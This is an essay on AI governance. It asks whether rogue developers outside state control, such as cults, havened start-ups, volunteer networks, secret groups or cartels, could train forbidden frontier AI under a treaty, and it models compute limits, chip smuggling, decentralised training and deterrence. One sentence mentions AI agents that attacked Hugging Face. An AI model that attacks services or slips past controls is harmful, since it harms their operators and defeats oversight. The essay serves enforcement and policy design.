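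Aum also attracted capable people. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists physicists, doctors and chemists among the cult's members. Aum's spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had worked as an engineer at Japan's space agency. Its chief scientist reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. So a group with bizarre beliefs could recruit specialists partly by offering them the chance to do their work.

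Much of what Aum Shinrikyo attempted came to nothing. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the study, describes members searching Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine and buying land in Australia to look for uranium. They drove around Tokyo spraying what they believed to be biological weapons, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member fell into a vat of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

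They kept trying, and their chemical weapons worked. In June 1994 they released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges in a lawsuit involving the cult. The judges survived, but the gas killed seven or eight other people, depending on the source. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*, a report on Danzig's findings. The Senate staff learned that the cult attacked because soldiers who had joined it had warned of a coming police raid. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his senior followers in July 2018, according to *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow of its former self*.

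Japan was a rich country with capable police, and for years it didn't stop a cult that was murdering people and building weapons. Officials didn't know about the weapons programmes, and the country's religious freedom law made them reluctant to look. Danzig's team called the police pursuit "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action was very disruptive to the cult. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because a long run of failures doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

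Aum is weaker evidence about AI. It never tried to build an AI, and most of its plans failed because it lacked practical skills that money didn't supply. It also fails Torres's test for wanting extinction, since Asahara expected his followers to survive the catastrophe. A cult like Aum might avoid superintelligence if its leaders believed it would kill them too. But Asahara promised salvation even to followers who died in the final war, and people who believe that have less reason to fear death. They may also be sure that a superintelligence would spare them. Aum shows that a group with money and scientists can want a catastrophe, but not that it could cause one with AI.

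### The unilateralist's curse

Developers with good intentions are probably a bigger worry. Torres thinks far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. The unilateralist's curse, which Rendall and colleagues apply to AI, explains how such an accident can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues model a situation in which several people can each carry out a project alone. Nobody knows the project's true value to the world, *V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each person's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative, and each person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. All of them are trying to do what is best for the world.

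Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. One developer wrongly goes ahead if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time they hold back. Among *N* developers, the probability that all hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.84^*N*

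That comes to 58% for five developers and 97% for twenty. The group's average opinion may be quite accurate, but the project goes ahead if the most optimistic member is wrong.

The result depends on how bad the project is compared with how much people disagree about it. The table applies the same formula to worse projects. Its last column is for 72 developers, the number of research programmes on human-level AI in the 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite.

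| True value of the project | One developer | Five | Twenty | Seventy-two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 81% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 9% |

If the danger is plain to almost everyone, even a fairly large group will probably leave the project alone. The danger of superintelligence doesn't seem that plain at present. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill everyone, the median expert forecast is around 5%, and Andreessen thinks slowing down causes deaths. Because opinions differ this much, the top row may be closer to the truth than the bottom one, although the units are invented and nobody can measure *V*.

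These figures assume that each developer's error is independent of the others'. But developers read the same papers, use the same tests and hire from one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If everyone made exactly the same error, twenty developers would be no more likely to go ahead than one, and the figure would drop from 97% to 16%. If they shared half the variance in their errors, it would be about 65%. But when errors are shared and the common belief is wrong, many developers will go ahead at once, and stopping one of them won't be enough.

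Developers could also correct for the curse by asking, before going ahead alone, why nobody else has, and treating the others' restraint as evidence that their own estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for when projects are as likely to be good as bad. With two people, each should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and with four people only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse does not apply to all agents. It depends on people taking their own estimates at face value. But a developer who believes that the others are holding back out of cowardice or fear of the government will learn nothing from their restraint.

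Scientists have sometimes coordinated voluntarily. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February. But that pause was short and involved one professional community, whose members presumably cared what their colleagues thought of them. A ban on superintelligence might have to last for decades and would also have to hold for people outside any such community.

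Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people facing the unilateralist's curse should generally defer to existing institutions, including laws, when doing so would lift the curse. They also point out that this can fail across borders, because if every developer obeys its own national law and no international law applies, the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. A haven can therefore appear even if every developer obeys the law and every government means well. A treaty meant to fix this can suffer from the same curse, because if every signatory must ratify it, the one with the lowest opinion of it can block it.

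People who act alone are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may favor mavericks, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, builds on this concession. The record may look good partly because people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who did damage. Ellsberg's leak also couldn't have killed everyone if he had been wrong, so it gives little support for acting alone when a mistake could.

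### Large companies with the same beliefs

The first four motives are not limited to small or eccentric developers. A large company can want an enormous profit, and its executives can believe that delay causes deaths. It also has the chips, staff and money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of these companies, OpenAI, and Aum was not small either.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a developer's capability matters. If every developer has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to build something catastrophic, and five large companies would each succeed 80% of the time if they tried, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 50%. For a hundred small groups that would each succeed 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 1.6%. Under these assumptions, the small groups would have to be far more numerous or far more capable to pose as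 much risk.

*Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about global risks in general, noting that very few groups usually have the power to influence them. Torres (2023) later asks, in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Torres presents Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom" as an alternative approach and suggests combining it with the study of people who might want to destroy the world.

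Ideology is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Aum had between 40,000 and 60,000 members worldwide, and about a dozen people in the inner circle, roughly one member in four thousand, personally carried out its attacks. Many others helped in its factories, often without knowing what they were making, and the Senate staff believed that tens of thousands were innocent devotees. Membership of Aum was a weak predictor of willingness to kill, so a liking for open-source software or a belief in machine successors must be a far weaker one. Governments that watched everyone with such opinions would mostly be watching harmless people.

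The objection is right today, while no agreement exists and large companies are the most likely to build something catastrophic. An agreement that worked would change this, because governments can usually find large companies and give them orders. The remaining risk would come from developers of any size or belief whose host states couldn't or wouldn't stop them. Some of these developers would probably have links to the large companies. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, describes models, data, skilled people and cloud services as moving across borders and between institutions. The people behind the start-up in case (b) learned their trade at the leading companies, and the start-up might rent its computers from one of them.

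## Whether a developer outside state control could reach the frontier

How dangerous these developers are depends on what they can build. Running someone else's open-weight model takes very little skill or hardware. Improving it takes more skill and some extra hardware. Training a new model that matches the best in the world takes so many chips that only a few companies have done it. A rogue developer would have to do it while governments tried to cut off its supplies.

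### Running and improving a published model

Open-weight models are close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

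Open models are somewhat further behind at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first measurement of that gap by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warns that these results don't apply to other skills. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that puts a later version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

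The short lag of open models matters more if the leaders stop, because an outsider could then start from a published model only a few months behind them. But open models may have kept up partly through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The Decoder names distillation as a possible reason why the Chinese model Kimi K3 does much worse at hacking than the top American models. If distillation explains much of the progress of open models, their developers would slow down once they had no better model to copy.

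Running a published model is cheap. AISI's simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, that came to about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could avoid outside suppliers by running the model on their own chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen could hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

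A developer can improve an open model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the work is generating attempts, which separate machines can do without exchanging much data. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how the company Pluralis used one data-centre chip and 14 Apple computers in four countries to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The model's success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%.

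That is the company's own account of a small model learning one skill. A similar effort might make a much larger open model better at hacking or AI research, but that model would still be far from beating frontier models at most things.

### How long a training run takes

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still has the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though this figure is speculative. Newer models may have used several times more, since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

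Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's limit outside monitored facilities, would in practice average perhaps half their full speed of 15,840 trillion operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes

10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. Grok 4's run was 500 times larger and would take about 2,000 years. The table gives the same calculation for bigger clusters. Its middle column is for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model from January 2026 that took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

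| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 23 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 4½ months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 2 weeks | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 1½ days | 4 months |

The computing clusters that big companies use are near the bottom of the table. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. Sixteen H100s would need 84 years to do one such run.

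Big companies are no longer the only developers that can train models in the middle of the table. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a model with 535 billion parameters on chips donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), 23 billion of those parameters are active at a time, and the model would be trained on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run would need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 650 H100s could perform in three months at half their peak speed. Marin is a public project that publishes its progress, but it shows that an organisation without a frontier company's income can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP if somebody gives it the chips.

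Money might not stop a rich group either. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. Aum Shinrikyo's billion dollars would have bought 25,000 of them, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 15 months. The cult would also have needed someone willing to sell it the chips, a building, networking equipment, about 35 megawatts of power and people who knew how to keep the run going.

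### How quickly better algorithms shrink the job

Better model designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount halves about every eight months, or falls to roughly a third each year. At that rate, the same performance would take about 1/27 of the compute after three years, and the four-year run on sixteen H100s would take about 54 days.

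A patient developer would therefore not start a four-year run today. If it waits *t* years and then trains with the best methods available, it finishes after

*t* + 4 ÷ 3^*t* years.

The total time is shortest when *t* is about 1.35. The developer then waits sixteen months, trains for eleven, and finishes in under two and a half years. (Epoch AI reckons that runs longer than about nine months are generally not worthwhile.) By the same reasoning, the group with sixteen H100s could wait seven years, train for eleven months, and match Grok 4 in just under eight years instead of 2,000.

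Eight years of steady threefold progress is a bold assumption, because many improvements come from the large companies whose work an agreement would stop, and some may help only in large training runs. If progress ended on the day the agreement began, the estimate would stay at 2,000 years. Some progress would probably continue, because people can test many new ideas on a few chips. An agreement meant to last for decades would therefore have to slow algorithmic research as well as limit chips.

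The threefold rate is uncertain. The 2024 study gave a range of five to fourteen months for each halving. After three years, the four-year job would take ten days at the fastest rate and eight months at the slowest. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, suggested in December 2025 that the annual improvement might be as much as sixtyfold for developers who are catching up. At that rate, the job would take 24 days after one year.

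The two estimates measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models released up to 2023 predicted text. Scher asked how little training compute later models needed to match the test scores of earlier leaders. Followers have an advantage because they know the result is possible, and they can train on the leaders' output or concentrate on the skills that tests measure.

In Epoch AI's data, some later models matched earlier ones with far less compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 got the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about an eighth of that. Kimi K2.5, released half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher than it with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. These examples suggest that the Grok 4 column in the table overstates what it takes to match Grok 4, though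 two pairs of models don't establish a trend, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed.

The faster rate applies to capabilities that somebody has already reached. A rogue developer might catch up with the halted leaders quickly and then progress much more slowly, because it would have nobody ahead of it to learn from. It would have to go beyond the leaders' level to build superintelligence, if superintelligence is possible.

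### Training over the internet

A network of volunteers could in principle pool enough chips for a large training run, but home internet connections are too slow for the way ordinary data centres train models. In a data centre, the chips exchange updates to the model over very fast connections after every small batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

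Researchers have found two main ways around this. Each participant can keep a full copy of the model, train it alone for many steps, and send only a compressed summary of what changed. Or the participants can split the model between them, with each holding a few layers and passing on the intermediate results. Epoch AI thinks such methods could work even at frontier scale, although they waste some compute. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting training compute by a third, and the loss grows with more sites.

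Actual decentralised training runs are still small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest by compute, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. On a set of standard tests, the model did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

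The company Macrocosmos claims a larger model than Covenant-72B. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a model with 100 billion parameters, but its developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run was a test of the method and used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent. According to *ImportAI 449*, around 20 took part. They exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. Governments could probably disrupt a network like that by giving orders to a few dozen firms.

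Home computers are more widely dispersed and therefore harder to monitor, but they are much less powerful. *Agora* (2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/19,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. At that rate per machine, it would take more than six million machines to match Grok 4's run in 40 days.

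Volunteers have pooled computing power on a large scale before. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins for medical research, was fast enough that it could have completed a training run about the size of GPT-4's in 100 days. An illegal project would presumably attract fewer people, and it would have to keep them contributing for months.

Decentralised training has grown about twentyfold a year, four times as fast as frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised networks would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that they will gather enough chips this decade. If an agreement stopped the frontier from advancing, a network that started a thousand times behind and grew twentyfold a year would reach it in about 2.3 years. But networks have grown this fast while they were legal and could openly recruit owners of data-centre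 chips, few of whom would be likely to stay after a ban.

### Smuggled chips

Private sellers already get restricted chips past US export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips had all been H100s in one place, their owner could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about three months.

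Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. It also announced charges against two other businessmen. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

The smuggling of chips into China is good evidence that a government can't keep every chip from leaving the country, but weaker evidence that a rogue developer could use smuggled chips unnoticed. China's government doesn't enforce American export controls, so the buyers had little to fear once the chips arrived. It would have much more reason to look for smuggled chips if it had signed an agreement itself. The chips also went to many different buyers, while a rogue developer would have to collect thousands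 of them in one place or connect them efficiently.

Inspectors under a new agreement might also miss many existing chips. One supporter of the draft treaty guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A single owner would need about three years to repeat Grok 4's training run with 10,000 of these, and about three weeks with 500,000. But much of the missing hardware could be scattered in small collections. Chips also break down over time, so the stock would shrink if governments controlled new production.

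### Could a drug cartel do it?

Critics of the draft treaty have pointed to Latin American drug cartels as possible rogue developers. Cartels have a lot of money and already invest in unusual technology, and states have failed to defeat them for decades. The critics argue that if an agreement shut down frontier AI, a cartel could buy the idle chips cheaply and hire researchers who had lost their jobs. With no other developer making progress, the cartel might see superintelligence as a way to defeat every government at once.

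The objection is right that money and weapons can keep a host state out, even one that knows exactly where the cartel operates. The supply of cheap chips is less certain. Under the draft treaty, people could still run existing AI models on monitored chips, so chip owners would have a legal use for them and a reason not to sell to criminals. A cartel would probably have to pay more than the market price, but it could still afford thousands of chips if it found willing sellers.

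Power would be harder to obtain secretly. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes use, and they need it for months or years without long interruptions. A cartel can move a drug laboratory when the army approaches, but it could not move a data centre with its own substation or generators. Even if the host state left the site alone, foreign governments might see it from the air and attack it.

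A cartel could offer researchers enormous salaries, and some might accept, as Aum's scientists accepted good laboratories. But most people with the right skills could earn a comfortable living legally. To join a cartel, they would have to give up their careers, put their families at risk and trust an employer known for murder. Kidnapped engineers might do more harm than good, since they would have many chances to quietly sabotage a training run. Even with plenty of money, a cartel might lack practical skill, as Aum did.

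The cartel would also have to sustain all this for longer than the large training run itself. Developers first test their methods in many smaller runs, and after the large one they spend months refining the model. The cartel would need to keep its staff loyal and its suppliers silent throughout. Even with a 5% chance of exposure each month, the project would have only a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years.

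A cartel would also have less reason to try to reach the frontier than a believer would. Its leaders want money and safety, and an open-weight model could already help them with fraud or hacking at a tiny fraction of the cost. They have territory, families and businesses to lose, so governments could threaten them much as they threaten states.

The objection is stronger if the required cluster shrinks. A few hundred chips would fit in a warehouse with ordinary industrial power, and capable AI systems might do some of the work that now needs rare specialists. A cartel could then plausibly buy the chips, though so could almost any rich organisation.

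### What the start-up, the volunteers and the secret group could build

The start-up in case (b) has the best prospects, because it has experienced founders and a willing host state. Suppose it has $200 million and spends half on H100s at $40,000 each. Its 2,500 chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in less than two months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 13 years with today's methods. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the start-up could wait for better methods before training and still match Grok 4 in a little over three years in total.

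That roughly fits Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years for the next closest actor. With more money or a friendly cloud company, the start-up could get there sooner. If signatories denied it chips, it could only improve open models on the chips it already had. So the start-up could plausibly reach the old frontier within a few years, but whether it did would depend largely on its access to chips.

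The volunteers in case (c) probably can't train a frontier model this decade. If they rely on data-centre chips, there are only a few participants to find, and if they rely on home computers, they need millions. But they could already improve existing open models, and the start-up or the secret group could download and build on whatever they published.

The secret group in case (d) could already run and modify an open model on the sixteen H100s it may legally own. Training a new frontier model soon seems very unlikely at present, because the group would need thousands of hidden chips, power, specialists and years without a leak, in a country whose police are trying to find it. Its chances depend mostly on how long the agreement has to last, since algorithmic progress lets it do more with the same sixteen chips each year. If that progress tripled what the chips could do every year, the group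 could match Grok 4 in about eight years without exceeding the hardware limit, although the training itself might still be illegal. Enforcers would then have to detect the group by some means other than counting chips.

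## How enforcement changes the choice to defect

A developer that could build a forbidden system may still decide against it, because it expects governments to stop it or because it can do better within the law. A simple model of that decision needs four quantities. *B* is what the developer expects to gain by finishing, *F* is the penalty that governments can really impose on it, *R* is the reward for complying, and *d* is the chance that someone stops it before it finishes. A defector gains *B* with probability 1 − *d*, loses *F* with probability *d*, and forgoes *R* in both cases. Defection pays when

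(1 − *d*)*B* − *dF* > *R*,

so enforcement has to make *d* at least

(*B* − *R*) ÷ (*B* + *F*).

A one-in-a-hundred chance of owning a company worth $965 billion has an expected value of about $10 billion, a reasonable figure for *B* for an ambitious start-up. The table shows how high *d* must be to deter such a developer, with all sums in billions of dollars. The last column converts *d* into a monthly chance of being stopped, for a project that takes two years.

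| *B* | *F* | *R* | *d* needed | Monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 67% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 59% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 40% | 2.1% |

The first row is for a firm with $5 billion to lose. The second is for a small firm with only $100 million to lose, which will defect unless it is almost certain to fail. A reward of $4 billion lowers the chance of failure needed to deter the small firm to 59%. Without the reward, the same effect would require a penalty of about $6.8 billion, which is more than the firm has. Rewards are powerful in this model because a developer is sure to receive them if it complies, while it pays a penalty for defecting only if it is caught.

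To stop a forbidden project, governments have to find it and then act against it. If they discovered 90% of such projects but acted against only half of the ones they found, *d* would be 45%, which is too low to deter either firm unless there is also a reward. In a haven, *d* may be close to zero even though the company's location is well known.

The other quantities can change too. When the leading companies halt, a developer who continues has no competitors, so an agreement that works increases the gain from breaking it. Better algorithms let a developer finish sooner with fewer chips, which lowers *d*. But *B* should also include the developer's own fear of disaster. *B* is negative for a developer who believes, as the case for restraint among states assumes, that superintelligence would probably kill them, so enforcement only needs to deter people whom that case hasn't convinced.

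In the model, a 50% chance of $20 billion is also worth the same as a certain $10 billion. Most people would take the certain $10 billion, so a founder is probably somewhat easier to deter than the table indicates. This is less true of investors who spread their money over many such bets.

### People with little to lose

A person or firm is judgment-proof if a court can order them to pay more than they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 accident liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars' worth of damage, because it can't lose more than its $100 million.

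Such a company may also take too little care. Suppose spending $10 million on safety would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%, which saves $40 million on average. A company that could pay for the whole accident would spend the money. A company with only $100 million would save itself just $4 million on average, so it wouldn't spend the $10 million. In Shavell's model, when the law makes people pay for any harm they cause, people whose assets fall below some level take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

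A court can collect the electricity company's $100 million after the accident, but it couldn't punish a developer whose system had killed everyone, and a developer in control of a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. The penalty therefore has to come before the project finishes, which is why the model has no *F* for a developer that succeeds.

Very large companies can be judgment-proof too, because the *d* needed to deter them depends on the ratio of *B* to *F*. A *d* of 67% would deter a company worth $965 billion that expected to gain twice its value from superintelligence. If it expected to gain a hundred times its value, *d* would have to be 99%, the same as for the small firm.

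In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", whose expected liability shrinks proportionally, for example because the culprit sometimes escapes, and show that the two problems affect incentives differently. In the model, a government can make up for a low *d* by threatening a larger *F*, but only if the developer has that much to lose. The secret group in case (d) is hard to find and may own little worth taking, so larger fines would hardly affect it.

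One remedy Shavell discusses is to make firms insure against the full damage they might do, so that the premium would discourage activities that weren't worth the risk. But if insurers can't tell how careful a firm is, insurance could make things worse, because a fully insured firm doesn't bear the losses from its own carelessness. Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may keep out poorer firms that ought to be allowed to operate. These remedies might improve the behaviour of developers that apply for permission, but a rogue developer won't buy insurance.

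Prison is more promising because it can deter even a founder with no money. Suppose a founder would own a fifth of the $10 billion and dreads ten years in prison as much as losing $1 billion. Then *B* is 2, *F* is 1, and a *d* of 67% is enough to deter the founder. But somebody has to make the arrest, and a haven may refuse.

### Deterrence, denial and reward

Deterrence and reward work by changing what a developer wants to do. Denial withholds or removes something the project needs, such as chips, electricity or staff, so it also works on developers who still want to go ahead.

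In the model, *d* is the chance that an attempt fails, and it also affects whether a developer tries. Someone who would make any sacrifice to finish has a *B* so large that no *d* below 100% will deter them. But if *d* is 90%, they will still fail nine times out of ten. Denial matters most for these committed people because it doesn't depend on their preferences. It also has to be very reliable if there are many of them, because only one has to finish.

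Denial can therefore work whatever a developer's motive. The table shows how well threats and rewards are likely to work for each of the five motives.

| Motive | Threats | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Work if the developer has enough to lose | Work if they are large enough |
| Belief that delay costs lives | Weak on people who would go to prison for the cause | May work if they save lives |
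| Belief that AI may replace humanity | Work on the less committed | Mostly weak |
| Opposition to state control of computing | May confirm the grievance | Weak if they require a licence |
| Wish for mass death | Fail | Fail |

Selfless people can be harder to deter than greedy ones. A founder who wants money may decide it isn't worth the risk of prison, but someone who believes that finishing a year earlier would save a million lives may accept that risk. A personal payment wouldn't satisfy such a person either, but they might see less reason to break the limits if governments paid generously for medical AI that stayed within them.

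Some opponents of state control might accept a guarantee of limited freedom. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that could enforce agreed rules. They suggest that the chips should always allow small computations, a permanent baseline they compare to a bill of rights. That might reassure people who fear surveillance of everything they do on a computer, but not people who want everyone to have frontier models.

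Threats can also provoke the people they are meant to stop. Fear of a police raid led Aum Shinrikyo to dismantle its weapons facilities in 1990, but to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group that wants to cause a catastrophe may act sooner if it learns that the police are coming, so the police need to be able to seize its equipment before it can react.

Of the four test cases, the large company in case (a) should be the easiest to deter, because it has a valuable legal business that it may lose if it defects. The exception is a company whose leaders expect superintelligence to put them beyond the law.

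The start-up in case (b) has little to lose, and its haven protects it. Its researchers might return to legal work if they were paid enough, but denying the start-up chips would stop it even without the haven's help.

Most of the volunteers in case (c) gain very little personally. If someone gets $100 worth of satisfaction from lending a computer to the project, and the fine is $2,000, a 5% chance of paying it is enough to put them off. The organisers are probably more committed, but they can't train much without the others.

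Only denial is likely to work on the secret group in case (d). But denial can't take away the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would let the group own, and those chips can do more as algorithms improve.

If governments paid $4 billion to every firm that might otherwise build something forbidden, more firms would threaten to build it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, mentions an alternative in which only certified developers from participating countries could use large amounts of computing power. This rule would reward developers that comply and deny chips to the rest.

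### Suppliers and host states

Even if nobody can deter a developer, its suppliers may be easy to deter. Suppose a chip dealer could make $50 million by secretly supplying the start-up, but would lose a legal business worth $5 billion if anyone found out. In billions of dollars, *B* is 0.05 and *F* is 5, so a 1% chance of discovery is enough to make the sale unprofitable on average. For the start-up, with $100 million to lose, the same formula gives a required chance of discovery of 99%.

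There are also few big suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board describes a system in which a developer would have to notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computers would check that the developer had done so. Developers could get around some controls by renting computers in another country, so the rule has to apply to suppliers there too.

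Small middlemen are harder to control because a shell company that resells smuggled chips can be as judgment-proof as the start-up that buys them. Shavell suggests extending liability to others connected with the culprit, such as a parent company or an employer. This reduces the danger if those parties have assets and can control what the culprit does. A chip manufacturer that was liable for its resellers would watch them more closely, though it couldn't follow every chip.

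Host states also have much to lose. If hosting a start-up is worth $1 billion to a country, and losing access to foreign markets would cost it $10 billion, hosting is a bad bargain when the chance of that loss is more than 10%. The start-up works openly, so other governments could easily find it. They might not carry out a threat to cut off trade, though, because doing so would hurt them too, and a powerful host could retaliate.

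For a major power, the main penalty for cheating may be that its rivals stop complying. Aarne and Petrie model two states that already have an agreement on AI. If one cheats and the other notices, both race. Suppose each state values winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning the race. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%. This penalty matters little to a start-up, which may never have benefited from the agreement.

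Aarne and Petrie also use the model to compare deterrence with denial. If inspectors can detect violations but not prevent them, every state keeps chips that it could use in a race as soon as the agreement collapses. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is much harder, but a state that bypassed the restriction might gain a large lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

### States that can't comply and states that won't

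Threatening a host state makes sense only if it can comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the necessary changes take time. A state can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not holding any. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions, it has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, officials and money. Limits on AI are more like limits on sulphur dioxide, because private companies do most AI development.

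Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report. Rich countries can fail too. Companies in the United States and West Germany supplied Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, though their governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports.

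If Chayes and Chayes are right, punishing a country that can't find a secret group on its territory would achieve little. Giving it money, training and intelligence would be better. Chayes and Chayes also consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Their working assumption is that states generally keep their promises, which they admit nobody can prove.

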